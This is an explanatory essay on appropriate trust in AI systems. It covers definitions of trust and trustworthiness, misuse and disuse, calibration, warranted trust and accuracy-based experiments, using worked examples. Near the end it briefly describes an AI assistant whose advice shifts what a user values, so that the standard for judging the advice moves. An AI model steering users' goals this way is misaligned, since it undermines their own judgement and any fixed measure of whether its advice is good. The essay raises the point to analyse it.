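# Appropriate trust in AI: matching perceived to actual trustworthiness, and trust as a choice to delegate

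## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is appropriate when the user believes the system to be about as trustworthy as it is. The idea grew out of research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories, where trusting a machine too much or too little caused problems. Researchers now apply it to AI systems that help people diagnose patients, choose investments or write code. Many of their experiments study trust by asking people to decide, for each task in a series, whether to do it themselves or delegate it to the system.

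Every working day, a commuter can let her navigation system pick the route or pick it herself. Suppose the system's routes would get her to work on time nine mornings out of ten. That is the system's *trustworthiness*, a fact about how it performs on this commute and in this traffic, whatever she thinks of it. Her *trust* is her opinion of the system. She may put the figure nearer six in ten, perhaps because she remembers one bad detour. *Reliance* is the act of following the system's route, which an onlooker can see.

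A person can easily trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, describe a driver who claims to trust the navigation system to find the best way through rush hour but stays on the usual road. Conversely, a visitor to an unfamiliar city might think little of the system but follow it anyway, having nothing better to go on.

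The distinction between trust and trustworthiness is less contentious. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025), philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is an attitude of one party, that trustworthiness is a property of the other, and that both depend on the context. The commuter may sensibly trust the system on the motorway and distrust it on the farm tracks near her house.

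### Trust between people

One of the two definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most often comes from management research and was not written about machines. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so trust is a willingness to take a risk, which comes before actually taking it.

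This distinguishes trust from behaviour that only looks like it. In one of their examples, an employee works smoothly with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. The employee feels little risk, so he needs little trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, and for that reason nobody wants to bring bad news. Both examples apply to machines with little change. An office worker may use a program every day because the employer requires it, and a user who knows exactly when a translation program goes wrong may for that reason avoid using it for important letters.

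Earlier writers had proposed long lists of the traits that make a person trustworthy, as many as ten in one model. Mayer and colleagues reduce them to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a fine analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so a colleague who consistently pursues profit at all costs has integrity only to someone who approves of that principle.

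Their main illustration is a young employee wondering how far to trust a would-be mentor. A mentor who knows the profession and the company thoroughly is able to help, but may not choose to. Even if the mentor is also known for integrity, the employee may hesitate to confess an embarrassing mistake, since an upright manager with no particular attachment to the employee might use the information for the good of the company. A kind mentor without ability may tell the wrong people and damage the employee's career. The three qualities can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

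### Trust in machines

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the other much-cited definition, which covers both people and machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See describe three kinds of information that can support this attitude when the agent is a machine. *Performance* is what the automation does, especially how reliably it has done the task so far. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the user is using it as they intended. Lee and See pair performance with ability, process with integrity, and purpose with benevolence.

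For the commuter, performance is how often the system has gotten her in on time in the morning. She learns about process when she finds out that the system uses only current traffic and does not forecast it, so a clear road it recommends may have filled up by the time she gets there. Knowing this lets her guess how the system will do in conditions she has never tried, and it also steadies her trust. In the research that Lee and See review, trust with several bases tends to be robust, while trust with only one can be volatile, because a driver who knows only the system's record has no other basis for trusting it once it starts to fail.

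Of the three pairings, goodwill and purpose match least well. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a party whom the truster sees as having a will of its own, and a route planner has no goodwill towards anyone. Lee and See in effect attribute the goodwill to the designer. If users know what the designer intended the automation to do, they will tend to trust it to do that. Some philosophers think this still does not justify using the word "trust". Baltes and colleagues report the objection that current AI is not conscious, so it makes no sense to speak of it betraying us. They cite the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, who regarded "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense. Others have adapted theories of trust to fit machines.

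We can check the commuter's estimate of six in ten by counting late arrivals, without settling whether a machine can betray a person. That dispute would matter more if the company behind the system began to send drivers past shops that had paid for the traffic. The commuter might still arrive on time as often as before, but she would have misjudged something about the system that she cared about.

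### Attitude, intention and act

Mayer and colleagues describe trust as a willingness, which is close to an intention, whereas Lee and See describe it as an attitude. The difference matters because attitudes and intentions are separate steps in a sequence that Lee and See borrow from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In that sequence, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They often don't, so trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect reliance.

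Wisniewski and colleagues try to reconcile the two definitions. They read both as describing a person who weighs how trustworthy the system seems against the perceived risk of the situation, and they would reserve the word "trust" for the resulting intention. For experiments on delegation, it is more convenient to treat trust as a belief. A 1998 model by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman, which Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues single out as especially promising in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), defines trust as the perceived probability that the system will be reliable in a given situation. Under this definition, the commuter's trust is her six in ten, which can be compared with the nine in ten. It doesn't include her feelings about the system or what she does with it.

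Lee and See treat reliance as switching the automation on or off, but acknowledge that this is a simplification, since automation often has many modes and people can rely on it to different degrees. For example, the commuter might follow the system as far as the ring road and then choose her own route.

Research can go wrong when it treats the act of relying on AI as if it were the attitude of trust. Baltes and colleagues criticise studies of AI coding assistants that in effect measured trust by how often programmers accepted the suggested code. Some of these studies had co-authors employed by companies that want more people to adopt the tools. A programmer may accept a suggestion because a deadline is near or because little depends on it, and many programmers use these assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. Even if acceptance did measure trust, a high acceptance rate would not show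 that the code was trustworthy.

The same information can also affect people's attitudes and actions differently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users match their confidence to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

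### From more trust to the right amount

Designers have tried to increase people's trust in their systems for at least five decades, according to Mehrotra (2024) in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. Mehrotra considers this aim natural because designers do their best to build systems that deserve trust. But systems fail, and a design that simply raises trust also raises it when they fail. By the 1980s, studies of computer-based decision aids had found users who followed the advice even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant.

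In 1987 Muir, one of the first researchers to focus on trust in automation, proposed a model for calibrating users' trust in decision aids. Kraus (2019), in *The More You Know*, credits her with the standard that trust should correspond to what the system can objectively do. Drawing on the psychology of trust between people, Muir expected users to trust automation that was predictable and dependable and that gave them faith in how it would behave in unfamiliar situations. She predicted that trust would drop quickly after a failure and recover slowly. Lee and Moray later added the operator's self-confidence to the account.

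In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the two opposite errors *misuse* and *disuse*. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can show up as a failure to monitor the machine or as a biased decision. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. These often happen because whoever set the alarm's threshold did not consider how rare the danger is. If an alarm catches 99% of real faults and sounds falsely in only 1% of normal checks, but only one check in ten thousand involves a real fault, about 99 in every hundred alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore them is responding to a real feature of the alarm, but harm can follow when the operator also ignores the rare alarm that is real. Parasuraman and Riley also use the word *abuse* for when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effects on the people who work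 alongside the machine.

The harm from misuse is clearest in accidents. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take manual control even as it flew the plane into a crash. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the automated navigation failed, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The harm from disuse is usually less visible. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the potential benefit. But disuse of alarms and warnings can be just as deadly as misuse. Dzindolet and colleagues note that Parasuraman and Riley collected many disasters in which people had ignored an automated warning.

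Calling an act misuse or disuse requires a standard of comparison. Dzindolet and colleagues use a rational decision-maker, who relies on the aid when that brings the larger gain or the smaller loss. If the commuter gets to work on time on seven mornings in ten by her own routes and on nine by the system's, ignoring the system is disuse and makes her late on two more mornings in ten. If roadworks reduce the system's nine to five, following it is misuse and again makes her late on two more mornings in ten.

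The same group ran experiments in which people made both errors with much the same aid. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was there. A computer program also gave an answer for each slide. In one experiment the students saw the program's answer before giving their own, and they were wrong on 27% of the slides the program got wrong and 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted this as more misuse than disuse. In other experiments the students answered first and then saw the program's answer. At the end they chose whether to be scored on their own answers or the program's for ten randomly picked slides, earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Even among students who had learnt that the program was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their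 own answers.

The comparison is imperfect because answering slide by slide is a different decision from choosing once for ten slides together, and people would have missed some of the soldiers even without a program to mislead them. Still, the 81% is hard to attribute to ignorance, since these students knew the scores. When one of the experiments asked for reasons, 23% of the participants wrote that they trusted the program less than they trusted themselves. That is a sizeable group, but many of the others may have had motives other than trust. Misuse and disuse are acts that can result from over-trust and under-trust respectively, but they can also have other causes. A busy operator, for example, may misuse a machine because taking its answer saves the effort of looking.

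In 2004 Lee and See treated appropriate reliance as a design goal, and asked what information operators needed from displays and training for their trust to match the machine's real capabilities. Interest in the topic has grown sharply since then, especially in the decade from 2012, but researchers have not settled on common terms. When Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed the research on AI, they found no single definition of appropriate trust, which authors often confused with appropriate reliance.

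## When trust counts as appropriate

Researchers can disagree about whether the same user's trust is appropriate because they define appropriate trust differently. In *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) tried to define it precisely with a formula, which Mehrotra revised in a 2024 thesis.

### Trust as a belief about trustworthiness

Call the user h, for human, and the system a, for artificial agent. TW_a(h) is the system's trustworthiness towards that user, and B_h(...) is what the user believes about whatever stands in the brackets. The user's trust in the system is then

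T(h,a) = B_h(TW_a(h))

A person's trust is her belief about how trustworthy the system is, B_h(TW_a(h)). Her trust is appropriate when this belief equals the system's actual trustworthiness, TW_a(h). She over-trusts the system if her belief is higher than that and under-trusts it if her belief is lower. The commuter's belief about her navigation system is 0.6 and its actual trustworthiness is 0.9, so she under-trusts it by 0.3.

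TW_a(h) depends on h because the same party can be more trustworthy to one person than to another. Ability depends only on the trusted party, but benevolence and integrity also depend on who is trusting them. In Mehrotra's example, Alice trusts Bob to babysit her children and Charlie does not, partly because Bob once questioned Charlie's honesty, and partly because Charlie wants his children in bed at six while Bob prefers eight. The disagreement about bedtime makes Bob a worse sitter for Charlie than for Alice, so it lowers his actual trustworthiness towards Charlie. The old quarrel may lower only Charlie's opinion of him, in which case Charlie under-trusts Bob.

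The short formula leaves out the task, but a fair comparison needs the same task on both sides, which is easy to get wrong. The philosopher J. Adam Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, points out that philosophers have mostly studied trust as a three-place relation (one person trusts another with something) but trustworthiness as a quality that someone simply has. If the commuter's six in ten is about farm tracks and the nine in ten is about motorways, the numbers differ even though she has made no mistake.

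Reducing trustworthiness to one number can also hide errors that cancel out. Centeio Jorge and colleagues propose calculating how far a system should trust a human as a weighted sum of the human's estimated ability, benevolence and integrity. If we scored the commuter's trust in the same way, she could overrate the routes, underrate the honesty of the company that makes the system, and still arrive at the right total. Most experiments avoid this by counting only success at a task. Even then, the right level of belief is hard to define and measure, as the 2021 paper acknowledges.

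### Beliefs about the user's trust

A researcher who only wanted to compare two numbers would hardly need this notation. The Delft group wanted to build systems that help users trust them appropriately, and such a system has to keep track of how far its user trusts it. This leads to a belief inside a belief:

B_a(B_h(TW_a(h)))

This is the system's belief about the user's belief about the system's trustworthiness. "Belief" is a technical term from a common design for software agents. For a machine, it means a stored estimate about the world that the program can revise.

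Their example is a car that either a human or a software agent can drive. Normally the human drives and follows the agent's instructions, and the agent takes over when it detects danger. To decide when to take over, the agent must estimate how safely the driver will drive and whether she will follow its instructions. A driver who has little trust in the agent may ignore it, so the agent cannot judge how far to trust her without estimating how far she trusts it. It might get some of the evidence by counting how often she reads an instruction on the panel and then does something else.

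The agent could also use its nested belief to decide when to try to raise the driver's trust. Suppose it estimates from its records that 95% of its instructions are correct, and infers from the driver's behaviour that she thinks about 70% are. It could then give reasons for its instructions to raise her trust. This helps only if the 95% estimate is accurate, a condition that Centeio Jorge and colleagues write as B_a(TW_a(h)) = TW_a(h). If 70% of the instructions are in fact correct, the driver was already right, and the agent's reasons may persuade her to over-trust it. The agent would not find this error by comparing its two estimates.

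The thesis's change to the definition of over-trust therefore matters. The 2021 paper compared two of the agent's own beliefs, one about its own trustworthiness and one about the human's. The thesis instead compares the user's belief with the system's actual trustworthiness. The account is a proposal for designers, and the researchers have not yet tested it on users. They also leave open how beliefs about trustworthiness form, and they acknowledge that other models of trust include beliefs about risk, utility and motives.

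### Right on average, wrong on each task

The formula compares one belief with one fact, but a system's capability usually varies. Lee and See use three measures to describe how well trust fits capability. *Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. They draw it as a diagonal line on a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Over-trust lies above the line, and under-trust, which they call distrust, lies below it.

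*Resolution* is how finely a person's trust varies with capability. It is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, the commuter might trust the system to choose a route but not to predict when she will arrive. With high temporal specificity, she would trust it less on a morning of heavy snow, but if temporal specificity were low, her trust would depend only on its long-run record.

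Resolution can matter more than being right on average. Suppose a system gets 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard tasks right, while a user working alone gets 75% of each kind right. She has 100 tasks of each kind and decides before each one whether to do it herself or hand it to the system.

| What the user does | Easy tasks right | Hard tasks right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every task | 75 | 75 | 75% |
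| Delegates every task | 90 | 50 | 70% |
| Delegates only the easy tasks | 90 | 75 | 82.5% |

Suppose an AI system is right on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and half the tasks are easy. One user, who is right 75% of the time on both kinds, believes the system is right 70% of the time on every task. This matches the system's average, but she under-trusts it by 20 points on easy tasks and over-trusts it by 20 points on hard ones. Because 70% is below her own 75%, she delegates nothing and scores 75%, the same as she would without the system. Another user with the same accuracy, who knows how the system performs on each kind of task, delegates the easy half and scores 82.5%.

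An error in the average, however, may do no harm. Someone who overrates the system by eight points on every task, putting it at 98% on easy tasks and 58% on hard ones, still delegates only the easy tasks and scores 82.5%. Someone who puts it at 78% on every task also overrates it by eight points on average, but delegates everything and scores 70%. The score depends on whether the user's belief falls on the correct side of 75% for each kind of task. The user must also be able to tell easy tasks from hard ones before choosing, which not every system or task allows.

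*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) extends this point to a hypothetical model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than chance. People can still trust such a model on some cases if its mistakes follow a pattern they know. A credit-scoring model, for example, might be more accurate for some groups of applicants than for others. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, a loan officer can trust the model on the groups it handles well, although its overall accuracy has not changed. In the extreme case, a model would always be right about one half of the applicants and always wrong about the other. Anyone who could tell the halves apart could then get every answer right by reversing the model's answers for the second half. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its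 general performance than on knowing what distinguishes its correct cases from its incorrect ones.

People seem to differ in resolution. In some of the studies that Lee and See review, certain people's trust changed substantially when the automation's capability changed, while other people's trust hardly moved. Lee and See suggest that generally trusting people may be better at adjusting, though they offer this only as something worth investigating. They base it partly on a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. The result is surprising, but it is weak evidence about resolution because it comes from a condition in which the automation's reliability stayed constant, so there was no change in capability for trust to follow.

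### Matches that happen by luck

A second commuter believes her navigation system will get her to work on time nine mornings in ten, and she is right. But she has never counted her late arrivals. She likes the crisp map and assumes that a company that takes care over its maps also takes care over its routes. Her belief matches the system's trustworthiness, so by the formula her trust is appropriate. Then an update makes the routes worse, and the system gets her to work on time only six mornings in ten. The map looks as good as before, so she will still believe the system is right nine times in ten as long as she judges it by the map.

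Jacovi and colleagues would call her trust *unwarranted*, even before the update. They define trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. This means that, in principle, changing how well the system does what the user relies on it for (in their terms, how well it keeps an explicit or implicit contract) would change the user's trust. In their example, which also involves an attractive interface, a large development budget often pays for both a good interface and a good model, so the two tend to go together although neither causes the other. People who judge the model by its interface will therefore often be right, and will have no problems until the two differ in quality.

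Trust sometimes fails to match trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues cite a medical tool whose interface could increase doctors' confidence in it without significantly increasing their accuracy. They also cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists, who had some grasp of the mathematics behind the models, trusted them without warrant.

Asking people how much they trust a system cannot show whether their trust is warranted, because the lucky commuter and a careful one who counts her arrivals would both answer "nine in ten". Jacovi and colleagues instead propose measuring a person's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. A researcher could, for example, handicap the system or replace it with an oracle that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

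But the person needs a chance to notice the change. Even the careful commuter would not revise her estimate before she had driven anywhere after the update. If trust stays the same after a short trial, it may be because the person had too little evidence.

The definition also requires trust to change without specifying by how much. A third commuter might count her arrivals and, out of optimism, always add two mornings in ten. If the system succeeds on seven mornings in ten, she believes it succeeds on nine. Her trust is warranted because the system's trustworthiness helps cause it, but it never matches that trustworthiness. The second commuter's trust matches but isn't warranted, so neither condition guarantees the other.

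Philosophers draw a related distinction. As Baltes and colleagues report, they call trust *well-grounded* when it fits the trusted party's actual trustworthiness, and *justified* when it rests on good evidence. Trust that reaches the right level by chance is well-grounded but not justified, while trust based on performance reports that turn out to be forged is justified but not well-grounded. The forged reports also show that justification is different from warrant. Their reader relied on them sensibly, but the forger determined how much she trusts the system, and its real performance had no influence on her.

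Carter (2019), in *On behalf of a bi-level account of trust*, treats trusting as a kind of performance with an aim, like playing chess or shooting an arrow. Trust succeeds when the trusted person takes care of things as we entrusted them to. This can happen by luck, since a naive person sometimes trusts a stranger who turns out to be honest, just as a very poor chess player sometimes wins. Carter explains that such luck matters even when things turn out well because we value trusting well in addition to trusting successfully, much as philosophers commonly value knowledge above a belief that merely happens to be true.

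Carter holds that trusting well requires a competence, which is a disposition to succeed often enough under suitable conditions. How often is enough depends on the activity. A baseball player who hits safely in 30% of attempts may be competent, while someone who falls off a bicycle half the time cannot ride one. A competent truster succeeds often enough when she is in a normal mental state, nobody is tricking her into trusting, and the risks, and the effort and skill required of the other person, are within normal bounds. She can still be competent if an elaborate hoax would fool her, because it would fool nearly anyone.

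Trust can succeed by luck even when a person trusts competently. In one of Carter's cases, Inspector Pazzi is hunting an art thief and asks a museum curator, Dr Fell, for help because he knows Fell has always been trustworthy. The thief turns out to be Fell's lover, and Fell could easily have betrayed Pazzi. Pazzi chose sensibly, but any success would owe a good deal to luck. Carter therefore looks for a kind of trust whose success comes in the right way from the truster's competence.

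Carter writes about trust between people and sets aside cases such as trusting a climbing rope. The contrast between luck and competence applies easily enough to AI systems, but the two accounts define success differently. For Carter, trust succeeds when the other party does what they were trusted to do, whereas the Delft formula requires an accurate estimate of trustworthiness. If a system gets commuters to work on time nine mornings in ten, a commuter who estimates this correctly will still be late one morning in ten, while one who believes the system never fails will be on time on the other nine. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether trust matched trustworthiness.

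Writing on AI can easily leave out the requirement that trustworthiness cause trust. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) sorts cases into a four-box grid by whether a person trusts or distrusts a system and whether the system is trustworthy. Miller states that warranted trust must not be a coincidence, but the grid by itself puts the lucky commuter in the box for warranted trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes trust as warranted whenever the system is trustworthy, so the word no longer distinguishes luck from good judgement.

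Miller's advice to experimenters preserves the distinction better than the grid does. If an explanation makes people trust a model more, researchers can't judge whether that is good or bad without knowing how trustworthy the model is, since people should trust a poor model less. Miller therefore asks researchers to vary the model's trustworthiness and check whether trust rises and falls with it.

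### Making the system worse

If a user under-trusts a system, the designer can match her trust to its trustworthiness either by giving her better information or by making the system worse. The company behind the navigation system could delay the under-trusting commuter on three more mornings in ten. Her belief in six out of ten would then be exactly right, but the only change for her would be that she was late more often.

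Centeio Jorge and colleagues mention that a system might change its own trustworthiness to make the user's trust appropriate. They have improvements in mind. For example, a car that learns that its driver cares about helping others could begin to stop at accidents and call the emergency services, giving her more reason to trust it. The formula also allows a system to become less trustworthy.

Matching trust to accuracy on each kind of task doesn't guarantee good results either. Suppose a new system, right on 70% of both easy and hard tasks, replaces the one that was right on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. The user who believes "70% everywhere" is now correct about each kind of task as well as on average. But her best possible score has fallen from 82.5% to 75%, because the system no longer beats her on any kind of task.

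Trust can also become less appropriate when a system improves. If the navigation system goes from being right nine mornings in ten to being right on all ten, a commuter who correctly believed nine now under-trusts it, even though her mornings have gotten better. A designer who cared only about matching trust to trustworthiness would have a reason to delay the improvement until users had heard about it.

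In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the common aim of more trust. She gives the example of people who placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and who trusted too much. She says that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim", and so agrees with the researchers who want trust to match trustworthiness. But she adds that trustworthiness matters first, and that trust comes after it. In an interview with Times Higher Education, *Onora O'Neill*, she also remarks that it is miserable to be trustworthy and not trusted. O'Neill is talking about people and institutions, but the same order makes sense for AI systems. A designer would first try to build a system that is good at its task, and then help users see how good it is.

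Matching perceived to actual trustworthiness is still valuable when the system is bad and nobody can improve it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that if a system cannot do what people would rely on it for, its developers should want users to distrust it for that purpose. Users who know its flaws can avoid the damage and may still find another use for it.

### One term, several meanings

Researchers use a confusing set of names for these ideas in their experiments. In the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, the most common term related to appropriate trust was "calibrated trust", with 16 papers, followed by "appropriate reliance" with eight and "warranted trust" with six. Mehrotra and colleagues sort the terms by whether they concern a person's beliefs, intentions or actions, a division they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman.

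Appropriate, calibrated and warranted trust all concern beliefs. Like the Delft formula, the review defines *appropriate trust* as a belief that matches the system's actual trustworthiness. Trust is *calibrated* when the user reaches that match by correcting over-trust and under-trust during repeated use. A newcomer who guesses right on the first day has appropriate trust without calibration. Trust is *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Mehrotra and colleagues expect most warranted trust to be appropriate, but note that appropriate trust need not be warranted. They give the example of a shopper who correctly trusts a website because of its polished design.

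In this scheme, *well-placed* and *responsible* trust concern how a person intends to act towards the system. *Justified trust* concerns the person's actions, which must suit how trustworthy the system is. But one definition the review collected measures justified trust by whether users can reliably predict the output of an image classifier, and philosophers, as above, use the term for trust that rests on good evidence. So a user could have justified trust in one of these senses and lack it in the other two. The review acknowledges that its scheme does not always fit the definitions it collected, since different authors use the same term differently.

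Researchers also disagree about what "appropriate trust" means. Some definitions compare the system's perceived and actual performance. Another definition in the review doesn't consider beliefs. It measures the fraction of tasks on which people used the model's prediction when it was right and did not use it when it was wrong, and treats this as effectively the accuracy of their final decisions. That is reasonable when there are two possible answers and people see the prediction before answering, because rejecting a wrong prediction leaves only the right answer.

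This measure fails when people must choose whether to delegate before they see the system's answer. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the user who believes the system is 70% accurate on both kinds and keeps every task scores 30%, because the system is wrong on 60 of the 200 tasks. The user who delegates only the easy tasks scores 70%, for delegating the 90 easy tasks the system gets right and keeping the 50 hard tasks it gets wrong. A user who delegates everything also scores 70%, because the system gets 90 easy tasks and 50 hard tasks right. The measure gives these last two users the same score, although the one who delegates only the easy tasks gets 165 tasks right and the one who delegates everything gets 140.

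## What fixes a system's actual trustworthiness

The commuter estimates that the system gets her to work on time six mornings in ten, but it actually does so nine mornings in ten. Her estimate is too low only because there is an actual success rate to compare it with. A success rate is the simplest standard of trustworthiness, but there are others, and a system can meet one while failing another.

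### Rates, contracts and users

A system's success rate depends on the conditions. Suppose the navigation system gets drivers to work on time on 152 of 160 dry mornings and 28 of 40 wet ones. Its overall rate is 90%, but a nurse who drives only when it's too wet to cycle should expect 70%. Both figures are correct, so someone has to specify which mornings count before either can serve as the standard.

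Researchers usually get such a rate from a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the result carries over to real use only if the recorded answers are right, the cases resemble those the user will meet, and the world does not change much afterwards. For example, a model that classifies medical samples can do well on samples like those it learned from and badly on samples with rare features. The test must also measure what people rely on the system for, which may be more than a correct answer.

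Jacovi and colleagues use the word *contract* for whatever people rely on a system to do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil that contract in the given context. The contract may be a social expectation or a legal agreement, and Miller gives an example of each. People may expect an online shop's recommendation model to be accurate and fair, but not to provide explanations. Air traffic software may be legally required to calculate possible collisions correctly and within a time limit, so a correct answer that comes too late breaks the contract.

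Jacovi and colleagues suggest the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI as a source of useful contracts. High accuracy is only one of the 25 factors they list from these guidelines. Others include resistance to attack, protection of privacy and redress for people the system harms. Which factors matter depends on where the system is used. According to *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which builds on the idea of contracts, detailed explanations of predictions are critical for medical AI in intensive care but matter much less for spam filters.

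Few systems keep any contract every time. *Trust in AI* (2022) replaces "capable of keeping the contract", which sounds like a yes-or-no matter, with a score, the likelihood that a model will succeed on a given contract. This is a success rate again, but with a fuller idea of success. The paper defines the score as a subjective likelihood based on the available evidence, so it is an estimate of trustworthiness and could be wrong.

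Trustworthiness can also depend on the user. Mehrotra's thesis gives the example of a babysitter who suits one family's bedtime but not another's. The thesis proposes that an artificial agent calculate integrity as the similarity between how it and the user rank their values. For benevolence, the thesis borrows a formula from Urbano and colleagues. The formula gives equal weight to the average value of the two parties' past agreements and a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how regularly the trusted party has acted to the other's benefit. It needs at least two past dealings, and it would presumably give a high score to any machine with a good record, even one with no goodwill. It may therefore be measuring performance rather than benevolence.

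A credit-scoring model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose it decides on loan applications from 1,000 people in a city and 1,000 in the countryside, and 800 people in each group would repay.

| What the model does | City applicants | Rural applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses people who would repay | 20 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Lends to people who would default | 80 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
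| Decides correctly | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |

The model's success rate is 90% for both groups, so by that measure it is equally trustworthy for both. But if its contract is to refuse good borrowers equally often in both groups, it breaks that contract, because it refuses 2.5% of them in the city and 10% in the countryside. Who is relying on the model also matters. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a loan officer risks a default, while an applicant risks a refusal or a higher interest rate. A bank that mainly fears defaults can therefore rely on the model more for rural applicants than for city ones, although a rural applicant who would repay has less reason to trust it than a city applicant who would.

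We could try to include the user's interests in the contract, by writing "do not refuse good borrowers" for the applicant and "do not lend to bad ones" for the bank. This works if people can state their interests in advance and agree on what the system is for. It is harder with AI assistants, because people use them as friends, legal advisers, therapists and much else, and there is no agreement on which role's norms apply. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that what we may expect of a speaker depends on the speaker's role. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would hurt her client is not being dishonest, though the same silence might be dishonest outside that role.

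### Why experiments settle for accuracy

Most experiments avoid these complications by counting correct answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice. It takes its definition of appropriate reliance from this research, and the only thing about the AI that matters in that definition is whether each piece of advice is correct.

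Miller advises researchers to vary the system's trustworthiness, and requires a task with a measurable outcome and participants who have something to lose. This helps explain why researchers equate trustworthiness with accuracy, which makes these conditions easy to meet. A researcher can pay a bonus for each correct answer and make a classifier worse by adding random noise, but there is no known way to reduce a system's benevolence by a set amount. Mehrotra's thesis finds that much of the earlier research treated ability as the core of trustworthiness.

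An experiment that counted only correct decisions would give the credit-scoring model the same score for city and rural applicants. It would also treat all errors as equally bad, although a missed tumour usually harms a patient more than an unnecessary scan. Experimenters could give some errors more weight, but they would have to know which errors matter most, and their participants may not be able to tell them. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

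### Decisions with no correct answer to check

A more radical objection is that many decisions have no standard for trust to match, however carefully researchers choose their measures. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) gives the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in an unfamiliar trail as a thunderstorm approaches. Fog hides both paths, so the hiker consults an AI tool, which recommends the left path because it is shorter. The left path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter. The hiker takes it, the storm gets worse, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker trusted a correct recommendation, but we can infer little from this about whether taking the left path was a good decision.

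Benk and Sokol explain the difficulty with a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, we know everything that could happen and what would follow from it. We may also know the probabilities, as in a game of dice, or be able to find them out. In a *large-world* problem, we don't know all the possibilities or consequences and have no way to learn them. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose work underlies the modern theory of expected utility, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large-world problems.

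They argue that calibrating trust presupposes a small world, partly because it requires a correct answer to compare with the AI's output. A person can check on a map which path is shorter, but can't look up which path will avoid a head injury.

The standard must also stay fixed while we compare trust with it, but an AI system can change it by changing what its user believes or wants. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether to take a better-paid job, and it advises her to turn the job down. If the conversation persuades her that free time matters more to her than money, advice that was bad by her original aims becomes good by her new ones. Benk and Sokol add that experiments tend to avoid this problem by artificially keeping the standard stable.

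Finally, calibration doesn't question how the decision is framed. The tool compared the left path with the right one, but the hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back, or called someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol borrow a list of eight strategies for making hard decisions from Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who call the choice of a strategy a *second-order decision*. The list includes delegating, following a rule, and proceeding by small steps. Asking whether the AI deserves trust is asking whether it would make a good delegate, but the hiker might have done better with a strategy other than delegating.

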